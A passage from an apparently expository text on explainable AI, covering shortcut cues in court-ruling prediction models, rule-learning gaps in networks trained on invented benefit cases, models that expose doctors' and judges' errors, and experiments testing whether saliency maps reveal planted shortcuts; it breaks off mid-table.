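A network that predicts court rulings reads the facts of a case and estimates how the court will rule, for example whether a state has violated someone's rights. Researchers hope such models could help people judge whether a claim is worth bringing. The network learns its own rules from past judgments, so there is no published formula to check it against, as there was for the Dutch inspectors with OxRec's code.

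Much of this research uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a model published in 2016 that correctly predicted 79 per cent of rulings in a set of 584 cases. Critics who applied similar methods to larger datasets got lower accuracy. In 2019 neural networks reached 82 per cent on about 11,000 cases.

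These figures are usually no help to an applicant, because the models usually use the account of the facts in the finished judgment rather than what people know before the ruling. Court staff draft that account during the proceedings but don't finalise it until the court has decided. It may highlight the authorities' efforts if the court ruled for the state, or their failures if it ruled against the state, so the text can reveal the result without stating it.

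### Cues in the Strasbourg judgments

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found cruder clues to the outcome in a widely used dataset for predicting whether the court found any violation. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning that the court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining the complaint. The facts in these cases begin with the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. Other judgments put those details in a separate section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out.

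As a result, the word "represented" appears in 68 per cent of the "no violation" texts and only 17 per cent of the "violation" texts. A program that answered "no violation" whenever it found that word, and "violation" otherwise, would be right on about three-quarters of the training cases. Paragraph numbers are another cue, because the procedure section comes first in admissible cases and their facts therefore start at a higher number. The first paragraph number averages 6.1 in the "violation" texts and 1.8 in the others.

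To see which words their networks relied on, the researchers used integrated gradients, a feature attribution method:

a_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

F is the network's output, x_i is one of the numbers that represent the text, and b_i is its value in a neutral starting text, usually a blank one. The method moves from the starting text (t = 0) to the real one (t = 1) and adds up the effect of each number along the way. Suppose "represented" raises the score for "no violation" from 0.1 to 0.9 during the first half of this process and has no effect in the second. Integrated gradients would give the word a value of 0.8, while a plain gradient, which measures only the effect of a small change to the finished text, would give it 0.

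Very simple models also used many of the words with high attributions to predict the ruling, including "represented". When the researchers inserted just that word into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation, trained networks changed their predictions, but the researchers don't report how often this happened.

The team looked for more cues by training small decision trees, each of which applies up to three checks in a row to the words in a text. After each round, they removed the words the trees had used and trained new trees to find less obvious cues. Oana Ichim, an expert on the court, then sorted the words, counting a word as relevant if it could enter into legal reasoning on its own. For the task of predicting any violation, she rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". In another task she rejected "religious",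 a choice that another lawyer might dispute. The team also treated the length of the text and the identity of the accused state as irrelevant.

The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had also used a simpler model to infer what their network had probably learned. Santosh and colleagues went further and tested the network itself.

### Removing the cues

The researchers deleted the paragraph numbers and used adversarial training against the other cues. They added smaller networks that guess the state, the text's length and the presence of the rejected words from the main network's internal summary of the case. Training adjusts that summary to reduce

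L_ruling − Σ λ_k L_k

L_ruling is the error in predicting the ruling, L_k is the error in guessing cue k, and λ_k sets how much that cue matters. Suppose the ruling error is 0.4, the error in guessing the state is 1, and λ is 0.1. The total is 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. If a change to the summary raises the error in guessing the state to 2, the total falls to 0.4 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Training therefore favours summaries that hide the state, provided they still predict the ruling well.

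To measure agreement with experts, the team gave each paragraph a score, Σa_i² / √n, where the a_i are the attributions of its n words. If an expert had marked five paragraphs as relevant, the team took the model's five highest-scoring paragraphs and counted how many the expert had also marked.

The predictions were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. F1 combines how often the model was right when it predicted that answer with the share of cases with that answer that it found. With two possible answers, guessing scores about 50 out of 100.

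| Version of the network | Any violation: agreement | Any violation: macro-F1 | Which article: agreement | Which article: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | 28.2% | – | 36.7% | – |
| Original | 29.7% | 81.2 | 40.1% | 58.8 |
| No paragraph numbers | 31.5% | 82.7 | 41.9% | 58.4 |
| All identified cues countered | 34.5% | 81.5 | 46.0% | 58.1 |

The original network predicted violations fairly well, but the paragraphs it relied on matched the expert's choices hardly better than random paragraphs did. Countering the cues improved the match a little, though the final network still missed about two-thirds of the expert's paragraphs in the first task. The samples were small, with at most 50 cases each. In the first task, Ichim had chosen both the irrelevant words and the relevant paragraphs, so the improvement partly reflects her view of the law. The second task is better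 evidence because the marked paragraphs came from an earlier study.

Macro-F1 barely changed, so it could not have revealed the problem. The problem appeared when the team removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases only. The original network's score fell to 51.2, about the level of guessing, which shows that it had relied on the paragraph numbers. It had not needed them, since the network trained without them did slightly better.

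### Hindsight in employment judgments

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, for clues that give away the outcome. The researchers' models used a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. Language models had extracted both the description and the summary from the finished judgment. The researchers tested the prediction models on 1,128 claims whose outcomes a human expert had taken from the full judgments.

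The best model was simple enough to read, with a weight for each of 5,000 three-word phrases, and had a macro-F1 of 62.3. Legal experts who saw the same summaries scored about 51. DeepSeek, a general language model, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five.

The researchers had DeepSeek flag which of the 5,000 phrases revealed the outcome. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to", and these were more likely than the others to have large weights. The researchers then tested how much the flagged phrases mattered.

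| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3 |
| Model trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Original model, flagged phrases removed from the test cases | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |

Four per cent of the phrases were enough to outperform the legal experts, but one phrase the paper gives as an example of leakage, "unauthorised deduction from", could simply describe a claim about wages. A claimant could write that before the case was decided. A law professor who checked 30 of the phrases agreed with DeepSeek on only 53 per cent of them, and a doctoral student agreed on 67 per cent.

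Removing the phrases from the test cases lowered the original model's score by only 1.4 points, so the model didn't depend on them heavily. Watson and colleagues take the retrained model's score as a sign that the judgments contain useful information besides the giveaways. That is plausible, but any hindsight in the judgments that nobody flagged would also keep the score up. A better test would use the forms that the two sides file before the hearing, but researchers mostly cannot get them. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier Strasbourg study in which models did worse on documents from before the judgment. They note that such documents may also lack facts that later influenced the court.

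### Invented cases with known rules

Nobody can write down all the rules behind real judgments, which makes it hard to tell what a network has failed to learn. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this difficulty by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. To qualify, a person must

- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- have paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years
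- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

He trained three networks on 2,400 invented cases that included 52 irrelevant facts about each person. The networks were right on about 99 per cent of 2,000 new cases. He then varied the facts behind one rule while keeping the other five satisfied. All three networks treated the distance rule as satisfied whatever the distance, and two of them did the same with the age rule.

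Later work on the same benefit gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with £1,569 in capital who has paid four of her five contributions. She is in the UK and lives 74 miles from the hospital where her husband is an out-patient. She meets every rule. To show the gap, the table compares her case with two altered versions of it.

| Case | Correct decision | Network that ignores distance |
|---|---|---|
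| Lives 74 miles away | Pay | Pay |
| Lives 20 miles away | Refuse | Pay |
| Lives 20 miles away and is absent from the UK | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the second case exposes the error. In the third, the network gives the right answer because of a different rule. Most of the ineligible people in Bench-Capon's ordinary test failed several rules at once.

He calculated how well a network could do with only four of the six rules. Of 2,400 cases, 1,200 are ineligible, with 200 designed to fail each rule. The network correctly rejects the 800 designed to fail the four rules it has learned. The other 400 each have about a one-in-two chance of failing each of those four rules by accident, so the network wrongly accepts only 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25. It gets 2,375 of the 2,400 cases right, or 99 per cent.

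When every ineligible person failed exactly one rule, Bench-Capon's networks scored only 72 to 77 per cent. Applying four rules perfectly would have given 83 per cent, so the networks had probably learned some of the other rules imperfectly too.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and wrote dedicated test sets for single rules. These are the results for their simplest network:

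| Training cases | Ordinary test | Distance rule test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400, ineligible people often fail several rules | 99.0% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 of the same kind | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, ineligible people fail exactly one rule | 99.6% | 97.2% |

Adding more data of the same kind helped only a little. Better-chosen cases almost fixed the problem, but choosing them requires someone who already knows the rules.

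The researchers also reduced a real law, the Dutch rules on when a person must pay for damage they caused, to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these correctly decided 98 to 99 per cent of ordinary test cases. Yet they largely ignored imputability, the requirement that the act be attributable to the person. The paper reports that when only this requirement was missing, a network wrongly answered that the person must pay in 87.5 per cent of cases. However, the networks' overall accuracy on that test was 91 to 94 per cent, which implies that they erred in between about half and three-quarters of those cases. Always answering "must pay" would have scored 87.5 per cent on the same test.

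### When attribution missed the broken rule

The benefit networks also provide a test of feature attribution, because the researchers knew which rules the networks had failed to learn. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two common methods, SHAP and LIME, to the networks. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a method from game theory. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case.

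For the network trained on 2,400 cases, SHAP attributed about as much influence to distance as to the irrelevant facts, and the patient's type was not among the top 20 inputs. Someone who knew the benefit rules would have noticed the problem. After training on 50,000 cases, both inputs ranked high, but the network was still wrong in over a third of the distance tests. SHAP showed that the network used distance, but not that it applied the wrong rule. A network that set the limit at 30 miles instead of 50 could produce the same kind of chart and be wrong about everyone between those distances.

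### Language models on Strasbourg cases

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict recent European Court of Human Rights rulings on freedom of expression and give reasons. They tested it on 22 cases under three sets of instructions. The model got 18 right with basic instructions, and 17 right with either an expert's step-by-step method or a method it had drawn from the court's guide. Always answering "violation" would also have got 17 right.

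The model beat that score by at most one case, even though it had information from after the ruling. Its facts came from the finished judgments, and the researchers gave it a list of the earlier cases the court had cited in its assessment. Three law students rated its reasons as most thorough when it followed the expert's method, but thoroughness barely correlated with whether the prediction was right (0.08). Twenty-two cases are too few to rule out a modest ability to predict rulings.

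In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked smaller language models whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private and family life, then asked about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment, using the same facts. Across six models and 30 cases, the answer changed 31 to 59 per cent of the time.

Article 8 had been violated in only half the cases, so if Article 3 had been violated in none of them, a perfect model would change its answer 50 per cent of the time. Only one model's result was clearly below that. A control experiment gives better evidence of a fault. Rewording the Article 8 question without changing its meaning altered 14 to 23 per cent of the answers in the five models tested.

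### Research models and real advice

No court used any of these models to decide a case, and Bench-Capon's pensioners were fictional. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than for reoffending scores, which influenced sentences and parole decisions. The repairs also took place only in experiments.

The same faults would matter, however, in a tool that advised people or sorted their cases. Santosh and colleagues don't recommend using such systems in practice, but they mention that the Strasbourg court has considered predictive technology to deal with its caseload. If the court used their original network to decide which applications to examine first, a strong complaint could go to the back of the queue for irrelevant reasons. A new application would normally name the applicant's lawyer and might number its paragraphs from 1, and the network had learned to treat both features as signs of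 "no violation".

A model tested on finished judgments could be less accurate than its developers claimed when an employee uses it for advice on a new claim, because the claim form would not contain a tribunal's finding that the "claimant failed to" prove something. Claimants in the tribunal data lost more often than they won, so a tool that favoured the most common result would discourage nearly everyone from bringing a case, including the people most likely to win.

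## Explanations that exposed errors by doctors and judges

The researchers who examined the Strasbourg networks looked for errors in what the networks had learned. A model trained on past decisions and outcomes can also reveal errors by the people who made those decisions. If a model of hospital deaths shows risk dropping suddenly when a blood-test result is at a certain level, doctors may be starting a treatment at that level that they should have started sooner. If a model can predict from a defendant's photograph whether a judge will jail him, the judge may be reacting to the defendant's looks.

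Errors by people are harder to expose this way than errors by a model. Researchers can remove the marker from an X-ray and run the network again, but they can't repeat past emergencies with different doctors. They have to work from records, which leave out much of what the doctor or judge saw.

### How a treatment rule bends a risk curve

Lengerich and colleagues, whose creatinine curve peaks at a standard cut-off, searched hospital data for other effects of doctors' rules. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. In an invented example, an untreated patient's risk of death in per cent is twice the result of a blood test. Treatment has its own dangers and brings everyone's risk to 8 per cent, so it helps only patients with results above 4. The doctors in this example wait until the result reaches 6 before treating.

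| Test result | Risk if nobody is treated | Observed risk, all treated from 6 | Observed risk, treatment phased in from 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 10.25% |
| 6 | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| 6.5 | 13% | 8% | 9.25% |
| 7 | 14% | 8% | 8% |

If doctors follow the rule strictly, the observed risk climbs to almost 12 per cent, then drops abruptly to 8. If they follow it loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop. Either way, patients with results between 4 and 6 face a risk that treatment would have lowered. If doctors had started treatment at 4, the curve would have levelled off there without falling.

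To find such shapes, the team used additive models like the one for pneumonia. Their curves, built from decision trees, can contain a sudden step, which smoother methods would blur. At each possible step, a test compares the curve with a version in which a straight line replaces the step:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the straight line)

Suppose the stepped curve gives risks of 12 per cent just below the cut-off and 8 per cent just above it, and the straight line gives 11 and 9. If 12 of 100 patients below the cut-off die and 8 of 100 above it, T is 0.11, so the outcomes are about 1.1 times as likely under the stepped curve as under the straight line. With 10,000 patients on each side and the same death rates, T is 11.3, and the outcomes are about 80,000 times as likely under the stepped curve. A real step can therefore go undetected when there are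 few patients.

A second test looks for points where the curve switches between rising and falling. It reports only humps, because a dip usually marks the healthy range. The team also refitted the models to resampled sets of patients to see which shapes might be due to chance.

### Three decades at one hospital

Lengerich and colleagues applied this to three successive collections of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, covering 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

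| Measurement | Shape of the risk curve | Change between collections |
|---|---|---|
| Urea in the blood | Rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then stays level to 100 | Strong in the oldest data, much weaker since |
| Sodium in the blood | Rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 | Present in all three |
| Creatinine | Highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in the newest data than in the previous set |
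| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the rise at 80 has lasted |

A sodium level above 155 is a medical emergency, yet the model predicted a lower risk of death for these patients than for patients at 145, the top of the healthy range.

The newest collection also records treatments. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium passed 150, the level at which the risk starts to fall. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues would extend this care to patients with lower levels.

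In the older pneumonia records, risk similarly rose quickly as urea went from 30 to 40, then levelled off. The change at 40 was sharper for men than for women. The team suggests that doctors followed the cut-off more strictly for men, but doesn't report comparing the treatment of men and women in these records.

### Would earlier treatment have helped?

If a step falls at a round number, that is good evidence that people caused it, because whether a number is round makes no difference to the body. A urea level of 40 mg/dL is about 14.3 mmol/L, the unit many European hospitals use. If a step at 40 comes from a rule that American doctors follow, it should not appear at 14.3 in European records.

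Treatment is a less certain explanation for the fall in risk at high creatinine. Dialysis use first jumps at 3, but the highest risk is between 3 and 5. Lengerich and colleagues also write that treatment has made the risk lower for patients with severely raised creatinine than for those with healthy levels. For dialysis alone to do that, it would have to be better than healthy kidneys, so the groups probably differ in other ways.

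For example, someone who has lived with kidney failure for years can have very high creatinine when nothing new is wrong. Another patient, with a level of 4, may have kidneys that are starting to fail because of a severe infection. The first patient could be in less immediate danger and more likely to receive dialysis. That would produce the same risk curve and rise in dialysis, yet earlier dialysis might not help the second patient. The models adjust for the risk factors on record, but the team acknowledges that much about individual patients is missing.

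The team also simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and doctors' behaviour and produced steps and humps like those in the real data. The simulations show that treatment rules can cause these shapes, but do not rule out other causes. Lengerich and colleagues infer that earlier treatment would help, but say that prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a chosen starting point, will be needed to establish cause.

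The paper doesn't report any hospital changing a protocol because of these curves. The urea curve had already flattened before the study, probably because treatment improved and doctors began to consider urea alongside other measurements. The team wants guideline writers to check whether the round cut-offs in severity scores are in the right places, but it doesn't propose abolishing these scores, since doctors need something quick to use in an emergency.

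### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer had better evidence of mistakes because they could see what happened to patients whom doctors had not tested. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. An emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack must decide whether to send the patient for further tests. In a stress test, staff monitor the heart while making it work harder. In catheterisation, a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries and injects dye to look for a blockage. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke.

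Doctors ordered one of these tests in 2.9 per cent of visits, and 14.6 per cent of the tested patients were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained a black-box model on up to 16,405 facts about each patient to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, then applied it to patients outside the training data. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1 per cent received treatment, compared with 55 per cent in the highest tenth.

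| Tested patients, by predicted risk | Cost per year of life gained |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,352,466 |
| Second-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
| Highest fifth | $46,017 |
| All tested patients | $89,714 |

At a spending limit of $150,000 per year of life gained, testing looks worthwhile on average, but 62 per cent of the tests were not worth their cost. These figures depend on assumptions about how much treatment helps, although the researchers report similar results across a wide range of assumptions.

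Doctors also left many patients with a high predicted risk untested, and tested only 38.3 per cent of the highest-risk group. Some of these decisions may have been right, because the doctors had information that the model lacked. If the model's predictions were accurate, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of those patients, including every untested patient in the highest-risk group.

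The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is above 2 per cent. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1 per cent, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 8.26 per cent in the two highest-risk groups, which made up less than 1 per cent of the untested patients.

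Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. In that case they should at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Some high-risk patients had neither a test nor an ECG, apparently because their doctors had not suspected a heart attack, and 4.3 per cent of these patients had a serious event within 30 days.

Chance differences between shifts provided another check. Patients who arrive at similar times may meet different triage staff, some of whom are more likely to start the process that leads to a test. Across all patients, arriving on a shift that tested more did not significantly affect health. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, arriving on such a shift lowered deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

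This effect is surprisingly large. Even on the shifts that tested most, doctors tested only 32.3 per cent of these patients, so the extra tests would have to prevent at least one death for every 13 patients tested. Luck may have inflated the estimate, or the staff on those shifts may have been better in other ways. The researchers reply that better staff would have helped low-risk patients too, but good staff could easily make the most difference to high-risk patients.

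Estimates of under-testing also vary widely. The missing tests amount to 15.6 to 99.5 per cent of the number doctors ordered, depending on which patients would benefit. National Medicare insurance records also showed both over-testing and under-testing, but could not be used to repeat the ECG check or the comparison of shifts.

### A simpler model of the doctors

Being paid for each test could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why they also miss people who need a test. To look for a reason, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of simple models of patients' risk, each of which adds up weights for a limited number of facts, from none to 1,500. They then compared which model best matched the test results and which best matched the doctors' decisions.

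The model that best predicted the test results used 224 facts, and the one that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49. The additional information in the larger model helped to predict who had a blockage but not whom the doctors tested. The doctors gave roughly appropriate weight to most of the 49 facts. They seemed to go wrong by neglecting many small clues that matter in combination. Of the high-risk patients who went untested, 74.2 per cent were in the fifth of patients whose risk the 49-fact model underestimated most.

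Chest pain was an exception among the 49. It raises the risk of a heart attack, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. They suggest that doctors give too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack.

The evidence for this explanation of the doctors' decisions is weaker than the evidence that they made mistakes. The number 49 doesn't mean that a doctor considers 49 facts. The comparison covers only facts in the records, so a doctor whose decisions look simple may also be responding to how the patient breathes or describes the pain. Doctors may also test patients with chest pain because of hospital rules or fear of lawsuits. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

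The predictions showed where to look for errors, and the patients' later health provided the evidence of them. The attempt to explain the errors came afterwards. The paper reports no change in the hospital's testing. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025) note in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* that economists have learned much about how doctors make decisions, but that applications of this knowledge to improving care are still limited.

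### Booking photographs

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial is supposed to consider the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for other influences on these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Their data included 51,751 usable arrests from 2017 to 2020, and judges detained about 23 per cent of the defendants.

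A model that used the criminal charge, past convictions, age, sex and mugshot predicted whether defendants would be jailed with an AUC of 0.780. A network given only the mugshot scored 0.625. Guessing would score 0.5, so the mugshot alone gave 45 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing. By another measure of accuracy, its share was 27 per cent. The quarter of defendants with the highest scores from the mugshot network were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The jailing rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent offences differed by only 4.8 points.

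Researchers already knew about some of what the network had learned. It predicted a chance of detention about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. But sex, age, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, and people's guesses about the judge's decision together accounted for only 22.3 per cent of the variation in its predictions.

To find out what else the network used, the team created altered faces, as DeGrave and colleagues had done with skin lesions. Each pair showed the same artificial face changed to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. The team paid members of the public to guess which face the network rated as more likely to be jailed, and told them after each guess whether they were right. The researchers did not interpret the faces themselves because they might have seen what they expected to see. The participants' accuracy rose from slightly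 above 50 per cent to nearly 70. When they described the difference, many independently mentioned how well groomed the person looked.

The team then made new pairs of faces with the same level of grooming. According to Chicago Booth, people noticed that some faces were rounder, wider or puffier. Other participants rated real booking photographs for grooming and facial fullness, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. This check matters because the faces in the pairs were artificial.

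The features were also related to judges' decisions. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and defendants with the fullest faces 7 points less often than those with the thinnest. The links remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and the facial traits known from psychology. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised either pattern. The main findings held in 19,009 cases that the researchers had set aside until the journal accepted the paper.

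### Were the judges wrong?

A defendant's face could be a legitimate clue if it indicated the risk of another offence. In these data it partly did, since released defendants with higher scores from the photograph network were arrested again more often. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore calculated whether that link was strong enough to explain the judges' decisions.

A defendant's chance of detention was 6.1 percentage points higher when their predicted risk of rearrest was 10 points higher, and 7.0 points higher when their photograph score was 10 points higher. If judges used faces only to estimate the risk of rearrest, a photograph score 10 points higher would have to correspond to a rearrest risk about 11.4 points higher (0.6963 / 0.6103 = 1.141). Among released defendants, rearrest risk was only 6.1 points higher, a little over half of that.

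Nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released. For rearrest risk to fully explain the link between the photograph score and the judges' decisions, the score would have to be nearly five times as strongly related to rearrest risk among jailed defendants as among released ones. The researchers consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. However, the calculation covers only rearrest, and judges may also have considered whether a defendant would return to court. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, since police may react to the same facial features.

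Another problem is that the study counts defendants as detained if the judge offered them bail but they couldn't pay it. It counts them as released only if the judge let them go without bail or they paid cash bail within three days. If poorer defendants look less well groomed, some of the link between grooming and detention could reflect their finances instead of the judge's reaction to their appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither feature seems to be simply a stand-in for social and economic status, drug use or mental illness. Analysing the bail orders separately from whether defendants paid would be a more direct check.

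The study also lacks the police narrative and what lawyers and relatives told the court. In a separate experiment, members of the public decided whether to detain defendants in invented cases after seeing a criminal record and a face that the researchers had randomly altered. They were more likely to detain people who looked less well groomed or had thinner faces. Because the alterations were random, the experiment shows that the faces affected these decisions, but the participants were not judges.

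Ludwig and Mullainathan present grooming and facial fullness as hypotheses for later testing and say that establishing cause is beyond their study. They don't report that any court corrected its practice. Telling judges about the pattern might help them guard against it, but they didn't try this.

### Disagreement is not yet a mistake

The ECG result shows that scoring doctors against a model can be misleading. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent risk of a blocked artery, and 20 of them have one. The doctor also has their ECGs. Sixty look normal, and one of those patients has a blockage. The other 40 look abnormal, and 19 of those patients have one. The doctor tests only those 40. Compared with a rule to test everyone at 20 per cent risk, the doctor departed from the model 60 times but missed only one blockage.

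*Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* tested whether disagreement between a model and the recorded diagnosis could signal an error, using data from 6.5 million visits to more than a hundred emergency departments. Its score compared each recorded diagnosis with the one the model predicted, and gave more weight to cases with a higher risk of death. Clinicians then read patients' charts to judge whether a better or earlier diagnosis had been possible. The correlation between the scores and their judgements ranged from 0.231 to 0.358. The scores may help a hospital choose which charts to read first, but the correlation is too weak to establish that a particular doctor made a mistake.

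Errors are also so rare that most of a good alarm's warnings can be wrong. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* estimates a potential error rate of 3.2 per cent among older Americans admitted as emergencies with any of ten serious conditions. Suppose an alarm catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other cases. Among 1,000 such patients, it would flag about 29 errors and 97 cases without one, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with existing automatic alarms, whose warnings staff must confirm by reading the medical records.

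A missed diagnosis doesn't always mean the doctor chose badly. Testing everyone would find more heart attacks but also expose many healthy people to dye, radiation and a risk of stroke. According to the study of emergency admissions, nobody has defined what share of tests should come back positive.

It is even harder to show that a judge was wrong to jail someone before trial. A hospital that sends home a patient with an undiagnosed heart attack can learn of the error if the patient returns or dies, but no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble and returned for trial if released.

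## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments can show how often explanations fail, which published cases can't. Researchers can put a known error into a model, show people its explanations and count how many find the error. They can also test whether the explanations depend on the model at all.

### Heat maps of networks that know nothing

A heat map that looks the same for any network can't show what is wrong with a particular one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in two ways. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and made new heat maps as they went. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained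 on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces an image's outlines without using a network. On an X-ray, such a map would outline the ribs and heart, and a doctor might find it convincing.

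Methods that multiply each gradient by the brightness of its pixel gave mixed results. For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 5 and 0, and a trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and 4, the products are 0, 0, 15 and 0. A random network with gradients of −1, 2, −2 and 1 gives 0, 0, −10 and 0. Both maps highlight the third pixel because it is the only one that isn't black. The products differ in sign, but a map that shows only the size of each value hides that. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with integrated gradients on images.

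*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the random-network test depends on the images. If an image contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both outline it. The study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Failure on the original test may therefore reflect the images as much as the method. Passing is also limited evidence, since a map can depend on the network and still misdescribe it.

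### A hospital tag on children's hands

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in medical images. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, with 12,282 training images. The researchers added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the images of children before puberty. They planted similar shortcuts in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made other versions with a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

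To check that a network had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. The score was the fraction of answers that switched to the class associated with the cue, so 180 switches in 200 images would score 0.9. They called a network flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue.

The researchers then measured how similar pairs of heat maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

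| Heat maps compared | Hand X-rays, plain gradient | Knee X-rays, plain gradient | Hand X-rays, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and normal networks on the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Someone who suspects that the network relies on the tag will probably see it highlighted in a heat map of a tagged image. But the heat maps highlight the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to swap or remove the tag and run the network again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with COVID-19 X-rays. When the cue was a blurred background, every heat-map method worked poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

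The bottom row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and happens to open images without one. With guided backpropagation, the flawed network's maps look much like the normal network's. The plain gradient maps differ more, but a hospital with only the flawed network couldn't make that comparison, and the difference doesn't suggest a tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. Using a different measure, it found that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form people usually can't perceive. That is a reason to have programs search the heat maps.

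### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model identified dog breeds, so nobody needed medical knowledge, and about half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and didn't warn the others. These are the median answers:

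| What people saw | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Normal model, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
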